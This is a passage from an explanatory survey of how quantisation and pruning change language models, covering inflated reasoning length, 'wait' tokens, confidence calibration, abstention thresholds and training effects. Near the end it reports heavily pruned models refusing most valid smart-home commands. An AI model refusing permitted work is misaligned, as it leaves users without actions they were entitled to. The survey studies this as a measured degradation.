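| GPTQ, 3-bit | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 265 | 139 | 52% |

One problem was to find the largest eight-digit binary number and write it in base 10. The original model answered 255 in about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version also worked out 255, but then raised the possibility that "eight-digit" meant something else, and wrote about 5,500 tokens without reaching a final answer.

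AWQ made abandoned answers the most common kind of error, whereas GPTQ roughly doubled every kind of error, so the share of abandoned answers hardly changed. Even with AWQ, the other errors rose from 53 to 126, which means the quantised model also reasoned and calculated worse.

The count of abandoned answers is probably too high. GPT-5 had the correct answer and instructions to choose "overthinking" whenever the model had found that answer without committing to it. A model that tries five numbers with no good reason to prefer any of them may hit the right one by luck, and a longer chain gives it more chances. Lotfi and colleagues also note, in a web summary of *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, that they did not measure where in the chain the right answer appears. The model may often find it only after a long search, rather than early as in the binary example.

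### Why "wait" becomes more likely

To locate the damage, the researchers gave the original model and its 3-bit AWQ version the same text up to each point and compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, then averaged it separately for each token the quantised model chose.

The tokens with the highest average divergence included "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe". Digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest. Divergence also rose with the original model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. The rank correlation between divergence and entropy was 0.92, where 1 would mean that both rank the positions in the same order. Hesitation words were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at the most uncertain fifth of positions as elsewhere.

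This applies the top-margin explanation of flips to running text. Suppose a model has just reached an answer and gives "wait" a probability of 0.40. If rounding raises the word's raw score by 0.4, its probability becomes 0.50. The same increase in raw score would raise a token's probability from 0.001 to only 0.0015.

Such small changes add up if the model can write "wait" again after every new line of reasoning. If it does so with probability w each time, it writes an average of w / (1 − w) new lines. Raising w from 0.40 to 0.50 increases the average from 0.67 to 1, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the average from 4 to 9.

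Divergence measures how far the probabilities move but not in which direction, and Felicio found that compression had no general tendency to push close decisions one way. Even without such a tendency, chains could grow on average. If rounding moves w from 0.80 to 0.90 on half the problems and to 0.70 on the other half, the average number of new lines rises from 4 to about 5.7, because the increases add more lines than the decreases remove. Lotfi and colleagues also have some direct evidence of a shift. For every 100 mathematical and formatting tokens, the original model wrote 57 high-divergence tokens and the quantised model wrote 115. But in this comparison each model was continuing its own text, and a model that has gone wrong for some other reason might also write "wait" more often.

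*ReQAT*, which describes a way of training 4-bit reasoning models, instead places the main failures in confident predictions, such as those of digits and operators. Even if the right digit remains the most likely, noise slightly raises the chance of sampling another, and one wrong digit can ruin a solution.

The two accounts are compatible because a small average divergence can still have a large effect on the answer. Suppose that a solution has 1,000 digits and operators, and that rounding raises the chance of an error at each from 0.0001 to 0.001. The chance of at least one error then rises from about 10 to 63 per cent. The divergence at each position is only about 0.0007, compared with 0.02 when the probability of "wait" rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Ranking tokens by divergence would therefore miss this kind of damage.

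### What happens when "wait" becomes less likely?

Lotfi and colleagues tested their explanation by penalising words of hesitation as the model wrote. They picked 50 such words by hand and subtracted a fixed penalty from each one's raw score at every step. A penalty of 1, for example, would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.27. For comparison, they applied the same penalties to three other lists of 50 tokens. The results are averages over six quantised versions of the 1.5-billion-weight model and all five benchmarks, at penalties from 0.5 to 4.

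| Penalised tokens | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words of hesitation | 12 to 23% shorter | Unchanged or slightly higher |
| Highest divergence | Shorter at low penalties | Lower at high penalties |
| Random | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Lowest divergence | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower |

Making hesitation words more likely instead lengthened answers by up to 445 per cent. With 3-bit AWQ on MATH-500, penalising these words cut abandoned answers from 139 to 58 and all errors from 265 to 194. Other errors rose from 126 to 136, so the model seems to have got some of the previously abandoned problems wrong in another way.

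The experiment is good evidence that these words control how long a model reasons. The comparison lists add less support than they seem to. The random list contains tokens such as "goalie" and "REUTERS", which a model solving equations would almost never write, so penalising them could hardly change anything. The low-divergence list includes the markers that end the reasoning and the whole answer, along with "Final" and "boxed", which models use to present a result. Penalising those tokens makes it harder for a model to stop, regardless of how quantisation has affected them.

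The test also does not show that a shift towards "wait" makes quantised models write more, because the penalty worked on the unquantised models too. It shortened their answers by 6 to 10 per cent and raised their average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. The distilled Qwen 7B gained 3.2 points without quantisation but 0.2 with 3-bit AWQ, so the penalty widened the gap between the two versions from 6.2 points to 9.2. These accuracy gains are also optimistic, since the researchers tried eight penalties and reported the one that scored best on the same benchmarks.

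In the worst case, the 1.5-billion-weight model with 3-bit AWQ rose only from 47.0 to 61.2 per cent on MATH-500, against 85.6 for the original, and its answers were still about two and a half times as long as the original's. Lotfi and colleagues say their argument covers one kind of failure and is not a complete causal explanation. A more direct test would use the original model's probabilities only at the uncertain positions, let the quantised model write the rest, and check whether the answers returned to their former length.

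### The cost that an accuracy table misses

The time a model takes to write an answer is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. Quantisation reduces the time per token, and developers usually report that speed-up next to accuracy. If a quantised model writes each token 1.3 times as fast but needs 30 per cent more tokens, the user waits as long as before.

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) measured this in newer models, including Qwen3-30B. The table gives Qwen3-30B's average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks and the average increase in its chain-of-thought length.

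| Version of Qwen3-30B | Accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.8% | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 74.6% | 3.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 74.1% | 14.4% |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | 75.6% | 43.0% |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 74.7% | 19.0% |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 68.4% | 32.8% |

Round-to-nearest at 4 bits has the highest accuracy in the table, but it uses 43 per cent more reasoning. The small differences in accuracy mean little, because most of the benchmarks had only 100 questions and AIME had 30.

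The smaller Qwen3-4B wrote 276 per cent more with 3-bit AWQ, and its answers to one set of programming tasks grew from about 4,700 to 49,600 tokens. Some of that text may be looping, because Lian and colleagues used greedy decoding, and pruned models looped far more often with greedy decoding than with sampling. A very long average can also mean that most answers never finish. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes a Kimi model whose recurrent state, a running memory of the text so far, was reduced to 4 bits. The model averaged 63,400 tokens on AIME, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost nothing right.

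Longer reasoning can cancel out the time saved by producing tokens faster. Software for 4-bit weights let Qwen3-4B produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, but the model took 292 seconds on a set of mixed reasoning problems at 4 bits and 285 with the original weights. On a busy server, long answers also delay other users' requests. Lian and colleagues simulated this effect by making Qwen3-30B's reasoning 10 per cent longer without quantising the model further. For the slowest tenth of requests, the wait before the first visible word rose from at least 1,050 seconds to at least 1,400.

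Asking a quantised model for shorter reasoning is an unreliable remedy because it can lower accuracy. Telling the 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate things cut its token use on programming tasks by 30 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 81 per cent. Telling it not to think cut token use by 16 per cent without lowering accuracy. At 3 bits, every such instruction lowered accuracy by between 5 and 11 points.

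Changing the quantisation process worked better. With GPTQ at 3 bits, using worked mathematics problems instead of Wikipedia as calibration text reduced Qwen3-4B's average chain from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens and raised its accuracy from 28 to 65 per cent. Training the model with the rounding in place shortened the average chain to 9,500 tokens and raised accuracy to 68 per cent, compared with 8,500 tokens and 73 per cent for the unquantised model.

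## Does a compressed model's confidence still match its accuracy?

A compressed model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy, but the original model's may not have either. Quantisation to 8 bits usually changes little. At 4 bits, the average mismatch tends to grow only slightly in models with several billion weights, although results vary a lot between tests. In very small models it can grow sharply, mainly because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. Removing attention layers can also worsen the match before accuracy drops much. A system that declines to answer below a certain confidence can therefore give more wrong answers after compression.

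### Measuring the match

In a multiple-choice test, a model's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the option it chooses, scaled so that the options add up to 1. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the last two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Zero is perfect.

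Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first group and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which here is the average of the two gaps, is 0.05. If compression raises the two confidence levels to 98 and 70 per cent without changing any answer, accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the gaps grow to 0.18 and 0.10 and the ECE rises to 0.14.

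The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example it rises from 0.205 to 0.221, and lower is better.

Unlike the ECE, the Brier score depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave all 200 answers 70 per cent confidence would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the doubtful ones. A third measure, AUROC, measures only this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, AUROC is 0.62 before and after compression, because raising both confidence levels does not change their order.

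### Confidence in the true answer

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* was the first study of this question. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to quantise 13 models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families to 4 bits, then tested them on six sets of questions. The table shows the results for HellaSwag, a scene-completion test, in per cent.

| Model | Original's accuracy | Confidence in true answer: original | 4-bit | Confidence in chosen answer: original | 4-bit |
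|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 45.2 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| OPT-6.7B | 50.5 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.9 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 |

Confidence in the true answer fell significantly in all four models after quantisation, probably mostly because they got fewer questions right rather than because they were less sure of the answers they still got right. Proskurina and colleagues present the fall as a loss of confidence, but in this test the measure is almost the same as accuracy. A model that gives about 97 per cent probability to whichever answer it chooses gives the true answer nearly 1 when it is right and nearly 0 when it is wrong, so its average is close to the share of questions it gets right.

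The extreme confidence comes partly from the scoring method, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an option. Suppose two endings have 20 tokens each, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.50 in one ending and 0.45 in the other. The product is about eight times as large for the first ending, so the model's confidence in it is 89 per cent. With a per-token average, it would be 53 per cent.

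For the BLOOM and OPT models, the researchers grouped the HellaSwag questions by how confident the unquantised model had been. Quantisation changed confidence most where it had been low, the same pattern as with flips. Calibration error mostly rose after quantisation. For LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, it rose by 4.1 points from 37.8. It sometimes fell, as it did by 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model on a set of yes/no questions.

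### Why later studies disagree

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no substantial change in calibration. They quantised five models of about 3 to 7 billion weights with bitsandbytes and measured calibration error using a version of the ECE whose bins all hold the same number of answers. At 4 bits, the error stayed the same or rose in two Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral-7B. Most 4-bit models became slightly less confident. Confidence fell most, by 13 per cent, in Llama-2-7B on a test of toxic comments, but the model's accuracy on that test fell by 14 per cent, so the two may have matched about as well as before.

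In a November 2026 experiment with two very small models, confidence did not fall along with accuracy. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B 1,200 questions each and recorded the probabilities of the letters A to D. They simulated round-to-nearest quantisation with groups of 64 weights.

| Model | Version | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
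| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | 67.6% | 49.4% | 0.182 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8-bit | 67.0% | 48.7% | 0.183 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4-bit | 68.3% | 35.1% | 0.332 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Original | 91.4% | 67.4% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8-bit | 91.0% | 67.0% | 0.240 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4-bit | 90.2% | 61.8% | 0.284 | 0.75 |

In every row the ECE equals confidence minus accuracy, so the models were overconfident almost throughout. The smaller model's ECE rose by 0.15 at 4 bits because its accuracy fell by 14 points, a drop that measuring accuracy alone would have revealed. Accuracy would not have shown that the 4-bit model's confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). More careful quantisation methods would probably have done less harm.

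In *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how confident three models of 7 or 8 billion weights were in their own written answers. They either asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or showed it alternative answers and then asked it to state its confidence. After 4-bit quantisation, calibration error was larger in 41 of 48 comparisons. The error changed by at most 3 per cent for Mistral, but by up to 36 per cent for Qwen and 48 per cent for Llama.

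Half of those comparisons used a new measure, which Zhong and colleagues derived as an upper bound on calibration error:

bound = P(wrong) × (average confidence when wrong) + P(right) × (1 − average confidence when right).

The average distance between a model's confidence and the ideal, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is an upper bound on both the Brier score and the ECE. The Brier score cannot exceed it because squaring a distance between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The ECE cannot exceed it because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin partly cancel in the ECE, while the average distance counts both in full.

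The upper bound on the ECE can fall even when the ECE rises. In the worked example, the bound falls from 0.37 to 0.34 while the ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.14. Extreme confidence can also lower the bound. If 80 per cent of a model's answers are right, the bound is 0.32 when its confidence is also 80 per cent, but 0.20 when its confidence is 100 per cent. The overall result does not depend on the bound, since the Brier score alone got worse in 21 of 24 comparisons. But the Brier score also gets worse when accuracy falls, and the comparisons do not separate that effect from worse calibration.

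These studies disagree partly because one tracks the model's confidence in the true answer and another tracks its confidence in the answer it chooses. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 55 per cent and a wrong answer 45 per cent, and quantisation swaps the two. Confidence in the true answer falls by 10 percentage points, but confidence in the chosen answer, now the wrong one, stays at 55 per cent.

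The largest of these comparisons suggests that the quantisation method also matters. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on nine sets of questions. The table gives averages over six of them.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Change in ECE |
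|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit, with sample questions as calibration text | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | +0.002 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | +0.015 |

With GPTQ, confidence fell along with accuracy, so the ECE hardly changed. With NF4, confidence stayed almost the same and the ECE rose a little. Across all 72 combinations of model and test, four common 4-bit methods raised the ECE in 58 to 67 per cent of cases, not far above the half expected if quantisation made no difference. They worsened the Brier score in 78 to 86 per cent of cases and lowered accuracy in 76 to 85 per cent. The loss of accuracy probably explains much of the change in the Brier score.

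Model size may explain the most extreme results. Khan's smaller model lost far more than the larger one, and Proskurina and colleagues found that quantisation generally changed larger models' probabilities less. But Zhong and colleagues report that quantisation worsened calibration in Qwen2.5 models of every size from 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

Quantisation may sometimes improve the match between confidence and accuracy. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) compared six quantisation methods at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. Performance improved steadily with the number of bits, but reliability peaked at 4 bits. Calibration can improve if an overconfident model loses more confidence than accuracy. For example, if its confidence falls from 90 to 85 per cent and its accuracy from 70 to 69 per cent, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. However, the paper's measure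 of reliability also includes robustness to small changes in a question's wording, which quantisation improved, so the peak is not evidence about calibration alone. Both small Qwen3 models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) at 4 bits than at 8.

### Confidence in different subjects

A model's confidence may predict its accuracy better in some subjects than in others. If quantisation changed which subjects those are, a developer could not rely on tests of the original model. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) put the same 3,000 trivia questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in its original 16-bit form and in the 5-bit format Q5_K_M, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

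The experiment used two measures, AUROC and M-ratio, of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. M-ratio comes from research on human self-knowledge. It divides the observed separation by the separation expected from the model's performance on the task, so 1 means as good as expected.

| Subject | AUROC, original | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, original | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
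| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

The four subjects rank in the same order in both versions when measured by AUROC, but arts goes from first to last when measured by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 for M-ratio, although the published ranks give −0.2. Cacioli's explanation for the difference between the two measures is that quantisation changed the M-ratio's denominator by different amounts in different subjects, while the order of the subjects by underlying separation stayed the same.

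M-ratio may be too unstable to show an effect of quantisation. The numbers it divides by are small here, between 0.37 and 0.89, so modest errors in them change the result a lot. Science came last in an earlier sample of questions, with an M-ratio of 0.79, and first in the new sample, with 1.35, although both were tested at 5 bits. The stable order of subjects by AUROC is not strong evidence either. The original model's scores for history and geography differ by only 0.004, and with 600 to 950 questions per subject, each score is uncertain by about 0.02. The experiment supports only a more modest conclusion, that at 5 bits this model's confidence remained about as informative as before in each subject.

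### After removing attention layers

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, starting with the layers that changed their input least. Accuracy fell little at first. With 8 of 32 attention layers removed, Llama-3 8B's score on easy school science questions fell from 81.5 to 80.6 per cent, and Mistral 7B's from 80.9 to 79.8. But both models' expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise as more layers were removed, and it often changed by more than accuracy did.

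The ECE swung most on tests with very short answers, such as one-word sentiment labels. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that any disturbance fully affects a single token's probability but averages out over the several tokens of a longer answer. They did not test this. They also suggest that some layers matter for confidence but not for choosing the right answer.

The two Qwen3 models were an exception. Their ECE fell on the three sentiment tests as layers were removed, probably because confidence and accuracy both dropped and ended up closer together. If so, the lower ECE is of little benefit to users. ECE also does not show whether a model has become overconfident or underconfident, which require opposite corrections. These results apply only to removing whole attention layers, and pruning individual weights may affect confidence differently.

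### When a system declines to answer

Many systems use a confidence threshold to decide whether a model should answer a question, abstain or pass it to a person. In the worked example, with a threshold of 65 per cent, the original model answers only the 100 questions on which it is 90 per cent confident, and gets 20 per cent of them wrong. After compression, its confidence is 98 or 70 per cent, so it answers all 200 questions and gets 30 per cent wrong. Users therefore see 60 wrong answers instead of 20, even though compression did not increase the number of questions the model gets wrong.

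A test can also include abstention as one of the answer options. On SQuAD2, Yang and colleagues gave models a passage and asked whether it contained the answer to a question. After 4-bit GPTQ quantisation, calibrated on Wikipedia text, the models agreed with their originals on an average of only 74 per cent of questions. The share of questions they judged answerable differed from the original's by an average of 23 percentage points.

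### Refitting the confidence

The simplest correction is to fit a temperature T, which divides each option's raw score z before the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp( zᵢ / T ) / Σ exp( zⱼ / T ).

A temperature above 1 makes a model less confident. If the questions in the worked example have two options each, a temperature of 2.8 lowers the compressed model's confidence from 98 and 70 per cent to about 80 and 57 per cent, and its ECE from 0.14 to about 0.01. With the threshold still at 65 per cent, the model again answers only the first 100 questions.

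Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes their order, so a temperature cannot restore an answer that compression changed. Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each combination of model and test. On average, this made the quantised models' ECE 0.05 to 0.10 lower than the originals', while accuracy and agreement with the originals did not change. The comparison favours the quantised models, because the originals had no fitted temperature and would have benefited from one too. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference* proposes a similar correction, in which the model must choose one token from a short fixed list and the temperature applies only to the scores of those tokens.

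Zhong and colleagues instead placed a trained prompt of 256 artificial tokens before each question, which lowered the error in 38 of 48 comparisons. For quantised Mistral with "yes" or "no" confidence, the Brier score was about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a fitted temperature. That is a weak baseline, because giving every answer 50 per cent confidence would also score 0.25. The trained tokens also changed the answers. Mistral's accuracy on ARC rose from 64.8 to 74.6 per cent with GPTQ, so part of the gain came from training on the same kinds of question as the test.

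### Doubtful questions as calibration text

Refitting takes place after quantisation. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the change by choosing different calibration text for GPTQ. Their argument starts from the top margin, measured here in raw scores instead of probabilities and written γ. If quantisation changes the scores of the first and second choices by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the second overtakes the first only when

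Δ₂ − Δ₁ > γ.

If every option's score changes by less than γ/2, where γ is the margin between the top two scores, the first choice stays first. For example, if the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the margin is 0.6, so the answer cannot change as long as every score moves by less than 0.3.

This keeps the answer the same, but the model's confidence in it can still change. A model choosing between two options with a margin of 3 is 95 per cent confident. Changes just under the limit of 1.5 could shrink the margin almost to zero or nearly double it, leaving confidence anywhere from about 50 to 99.8 per cent. The paper gives the example of a model whose probabilities go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.95 and 0.05 with the same option still ahead.

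The method runs 1,024 training questions through the original model and ranks them by doubt, which is 1 minus the difference between the two highest probabilities. In the version designed for SQuAD2, the calibration text consists of the 96 most doubtful questions and 32 ordinary passages or questions. GPTQ then runs as usual. The choice of text is meant to keep rounding errors smaller where they can change a decision.

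On SQuAD2, average agreement with the original models rose from 74 per cent with Wikipedia text to 85 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement came from Llama-3.2-1B. The average without it was 94 per cent, which implies that it agreed with its original on only about a quarter of the questions. The average for the other seven models also rose, since it can have been no higher than 85 per cent with Wikipedia text.

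The same mixture was less useful elsewhere. On six ordinary multiple-choice tests, agreement with the original model was 81.8 per cent with the mixture, 83.6 with randomly chosen questions and 86.4 with NF4, which uses no calibration text. With AWQ on SQuAD2, switching from Wikipedia text to the mixture raised agreement only from 84.8 to 85.5 per cent, and the ECE rose from 0.21 to 0.25. High agreement also does not guarantee good confidence calibration, because a compressed model that closely matches an overconfident original will be overconfident too.

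### Averaging over answer orders

Some overconfidence in small quantised models comes from a preference for one answer position. At 4 bits, Qwen3-0.6B answered A in 78 per cent of cases, although Khan and colleagues had put the right answer in each position equally often. On one question about what to have at home during a power cut, it chose A in all four orderings of the options.

Averaging the probabilities over four orderings of the options, with each option appearing once in each position, cancels this preference. This averaging reduced the 4-bit model's ECE from 0.332 to 0.087 and raised its accuracy from 35 to 48 per cent. For Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits, the ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.086 and accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent.

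The method works only when there is a list of options to reorder, and it requires running the model four times. Storing the weights in 6 bits was more efficient for the smaller model, which then scored 51 per cent in a single run. Averaging can also produce a low ECE when the answers are poor. At 3 bits, it reduced Qwen3-0.6B's ECE from 0.514 to 0.054, but the model's accuracy was 26 per cent, about the level of guessing.

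### Setting the threshold on the compressed model

A developer who needs to limit errors can choose a new threshold by testing the compressed model on questions with known answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard procedure. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the errors among the questions the model would answer and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at 95 per cent confidence. The developer then picks the threshold that lets the model answer the most questions while keeping this limit below a target such as 10 per cent. Meeting a 10 per cent target takes at least 29 answered questions, even if the model makes no errors.

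On the harder ARC questions, the procedure reduced an uncompressed Qwen3-4B's errors from 12.6 to 7.0 per cent, with the model still answering 85 per cent of the questions. With the same threshold but a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model answered 67 per cent of the questions, and 20.3 per cent of its answers were wrong. Refitting the threshold for the new prompt reduced errors to 6.7 per cent, but the model then answered only 36 per cent of the questions.

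Compression can shift a model's confidence just as a new prompt can, so the original model's threshold may fail in the same way. Salem and colleagues report that their own method, which sets separate thresholds for different groups of questions, remained robust under quantisation. But if confidence becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, a new threshold cannot reverse that, and the model has to decline more questions to stay within the same limit. The test questions also need to resemble those that users will ask. When the share of hard questions rose from a third to a half, Qwen3-4B with a single threshold exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 47 per cent of trials.

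## Why does the same compression harm some models and languages more than others?

How much a model loses under compression depends on its training, its architecture, the calibration text and the language people use it in. The schedule of the last part of training seems to matter more than the amount of training text. The choice of ordinary calibration text makes little difference in 4-bit quantisation, but after heavy pruning it can determine whether a model can still write programs. Calibration text in the user's language improves a pruned model's predictions in that language, but helps its factual knowledge much less.

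### Do models trained on more text lose more?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models of 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised them with GPTQ. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more it lost. With the same number of tokens, larger models lost less. The researchers measured prediction error, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and fitted this formula:

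rise in prediction error = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/g)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. Because the fitted values of a and b are similar, the rise depends roughly on D/N, the number of tokens per weight. Each bit removed multiplies the rise by the same factor, so the damage grows quickly at low bit widths.

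Training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. A formula from Kumar and colleagues implies that extra training eventually makes a quantised model worse, because the damage from rounding grows faster than the original model improves. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error does more harm.

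*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in copies of the Pythia models saved at different points in training. The rise in prediction error from quantisation grew with the number of training tokens to the power of 0.53, so ten times as many tokens made the rise 3.4 times as large.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that both studies mistook an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the training text. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The researchers quantised copies saved during the training of six families of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. One model, the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for about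 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per weight. Its error from 4-bit rounding rose early on, stayed roughly level, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

Developers often change the data and the learning rate together in a large training run, so the researchers also trained small models themselves. They lowered the learning rate of a 160-million-weight model after different amounts of text, up to 100 billion tokens, and the final quantisation error was about the same each time. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with its original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, error again grew with the number of tokens. When they kept the rate constant until a short decline at the end, error grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight model and not at all in the 160-million-weight one.

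The number of tokens may still matter somewhat, given the growth in the smaller model, but it is a poor predictor by itself.

The proposed explanation is that a falling learning rate lets the model settle where its prediction error is more sensitive to changes in the weights. For a single weight near its best value,

rise in prediction error ≈ ½ × h × e²,

where e is the rounding error and h the curvature, or how steeply the prediction error rises on either side. If e is 0.1, the rise is 0.01 when h is 2 and 0.05 when h is 10. In the 160-million-weight model, curvature increased abruptly when the learning rate fell, just as the quantisation error did. Models trained at lower rates ended up closer to their quantised copies but still lost more, which also points to curvature. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since they did not change the curvature separately.

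Developers can make a model easier to quantise without training it on less text. Higher learning rates reduced quantisation error in models that performed about equally well before quantisation. Averaging the weights of several saved copies of a model also reduced the error. The published SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two versions, and 3-bit quantisation damaged it less than either of them. In SmolLM3's later training, training on long texts reduced the damage from 3-bit quantisation, while training on reasoning increased it.

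### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, compared the two designs on commands for household devices. They pruned three dense Qwen models with 4 to 9 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 35 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. They then retrained each pruned model on smart-home commands and tested it on more than 19,500 requests.

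Removing 10 per cent of a dense model usually lowered its accuracy by less than 0.6 per cent, but heavier pruning lowered it sharply. Removing 70 per cent of the mixture-of-experts model's experts shrank it to about 12.5 billion weights but changed its accuracy by only 0.37 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison favours the mixture-of-experts model. Even after pruning, it had three times as many weights as an unpruned 4-billion-weight model, and it still used about 3 billion of them per token. Smart-home commands are also a narrow task, and many of the removed experts may have been useful for other subjects, which the study did not test.

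The evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models withstand quantisation better than dense models. In the 2-bit tests in *Beyond 4 bits*, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B kept its whole score on written mathematics and programming, while the dense models Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini kept 62 and 51 per cent. But OLMoE, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, kept only about 64 per cent, so the design alone does not explain Qwen's result. In *UNICOMP*, a comparison of seven compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger found that pruning suited a mixture-of-experts model better than other types of model, while quantisation suited it less well. They suggest that current quantisation methods are poorly adapted to this design.

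### Wrong devices and needless refusals

The smart-home study also measured accuracy for each part of a command. To carry out "dim the bedroom light to 50", a model has to choose an operation (set), a device (the bedroom light), a property (brightness) and a value (50). When dense models were pruned by half, accuracy fell most for devices (24.2 per cent), followed by operations (21.1), values (20.7) and properties (14.5).

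Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruned models lose the details of a request before its general intent. They argue this is because operations and properties come from a short list that recurs in every home, while the model has to work out the device and value from the particular request and household. The evidence is weaker for devices than for values, because the gap for devices is only 3 points and the original models already made the most mistakes on them.

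Heavy pruning also made models refuse commands they could have carried out. The original Qwen3-4B refused 7.7 per cent of the valid commands in one test set. Removing half of the model raised this to 56.2 per cent when the removed part was a block of neighbouring layers, and to 80.8 per cent with FLAP, which removes parts within layers. The FLAP version also took no action on 99.9 per cent of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of such requests. A refusal may be easier to produce than a command, because it does not have to name a device or value.

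The original model's performance on a type of request did not predict how much pruning would harm it. The original model handled both simple and impossible requests easily, but pruning reduced accuracy faster on the simple ones. Accuracy fell most on requests that were only partly possible, by about 10 per cent for each additional tenth of the model removed.

### When does the calibration text matter?

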